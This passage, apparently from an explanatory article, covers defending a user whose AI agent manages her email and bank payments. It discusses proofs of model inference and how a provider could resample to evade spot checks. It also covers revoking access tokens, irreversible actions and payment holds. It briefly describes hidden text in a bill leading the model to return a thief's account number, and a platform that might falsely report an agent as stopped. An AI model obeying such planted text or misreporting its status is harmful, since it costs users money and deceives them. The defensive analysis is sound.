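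The proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding depends on how the machine orders its calculations, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Sable avoids this by applying its proofs to a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that this version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86% of the time. The proof applies to what users receive only if the provider serves them the whole-number version.

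Another approach is to run the normal model and check random parts of the computation. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, describes a system that does this. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, *k* samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)*ᵏ*,

the same formula as for the user's emails. If half the computation is wrong, 40 samples would miss it with a probability of only 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

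But in this system, the provider's own records determine which parts are sampled. A dishonest provider could therefore change an irrelevant detail and try again until it got a sample that missed the faulty parts. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups. For one group, the chance that any attempt succeeds is then at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹. The default settings still allow a provider to skip just under half the computation in every answer. Stricter settings are available, but they make the proofs require more resources.

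None of these systems shows that an answer is right. If text hidden in a bill leads the model to return a thief's account number, the proof is still valid because the promised model did produce that number. Song explicitly excludes the truth of information from outside tools. An operator could also give the model a forged email, or prove an honest answer and then send the bank a different payment. The bank's receipt is much better evidence of what happened to the user's money.

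### Cancelling the agent's access

To stop a compromised agent, the user has to cancel its access at each service, from a device that the agent can't control. Many services list the apps connected to an account. She should check those lists herself, because the platform's own list of connected services might leave one out.

Cancelling an agent's access doesn't always work immediately. Many services give an agent an *access token*, which it presents with each request. This token often lasts about an hour. The agent also gets a *refresh token*, which may last for months, to obtain new access tokens. If the user cancels the refresh token, the agent can't renew its access, but its current access token still works until it expires if the service checks only the token's signature and expiry time. A service that looks up every token in a central list can reject a cancelled token at once, although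 the lookups slow each request slightly.

The longest time the agent can keep its access after an attack begins is therefore

time to notice + time to cancel + time left on the access token.

Suppose an alert reaches the user 20 minutes after an attack begins, and she needs five minutes to cancel the agent's access. If the agent received a new one-hour token just before she cancelled, it could keep its access for 85 minutes in total. With five-minute tokens, this falls to 30 minutes. A platform that can download five emails a second could copy 18,000 from her mailbox in an hour. Shorter tokens hardly help, however, if she discovers the attack from a monthly bank statement.

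Permissions that expire unless she renews them also protect her even if she doesn't notice anything wrong. For example, the bank could ask her to renew the agent's access every month on her trusted device. If she forgets, the agent can't pay her bills, so the bank should warn her before the permission expires.

Recovery is harder if the agent used her password or a browser that was already logged in. She then has to change the password and end all open sessions. She should start with her mailbox, because it receives password-reset emails. She also has to look for changes that would let the attacker back in, such as a new recovery address, an extra registered device or a rule that forwards her mail. A payment might remain scheduled after the agent has lost access.

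The service should confirm the cancellation to her directly. Its record of refused requests could show whether the platform stopped the agent when told to. If the platform reports that the agent has stopped but the bank keeps refusing new requests from the agent, she knows she can't rely on the platform's reports.

### Actions that can't be undone

Cancelling access prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what the agent has already done.

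| What the agent did | Can the user undo it? | What would help beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Copied her mail | No | Access to fewer emails |
| Sent an email | Rarely, once it has left the mail provider | A delay before sending |
| Made an instant bank transfer | Usually only if the recipient or the banks cooperate | A delay for new payees |
| Paid by card or direct debit | Often, through a dispute or refund | Prompt alerts |
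| Deleted files | Yes, if she has a backup | A backup that the agent can't delete |

The payment method can matter as much as the speed of the alert. In the euro area, customers can normally reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason, whereas an instant transfer reaches the recipient's bank within seconds. A user who pays her electricity bill by direct debit therefore has a better chance of recovering from a mistake than one whose agent sends transfers.

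Services can also give her time to react. A bank might hold the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours and alert her immediately. If the payee is a thief, she can cancel the payment from her phone. The platform can't shorten the wait because the bank enforces it. However, the hold may also make her late in paying a genuine bill from a new supplier.

A delay before the agent can read an email would be less useful. The mail provider can't tell whether the agent will use the email to pay a bill or pass it to a thief, and the user would have to judge each email before releasing it. Once the agent has read it, neither she nor the provider can undo that.
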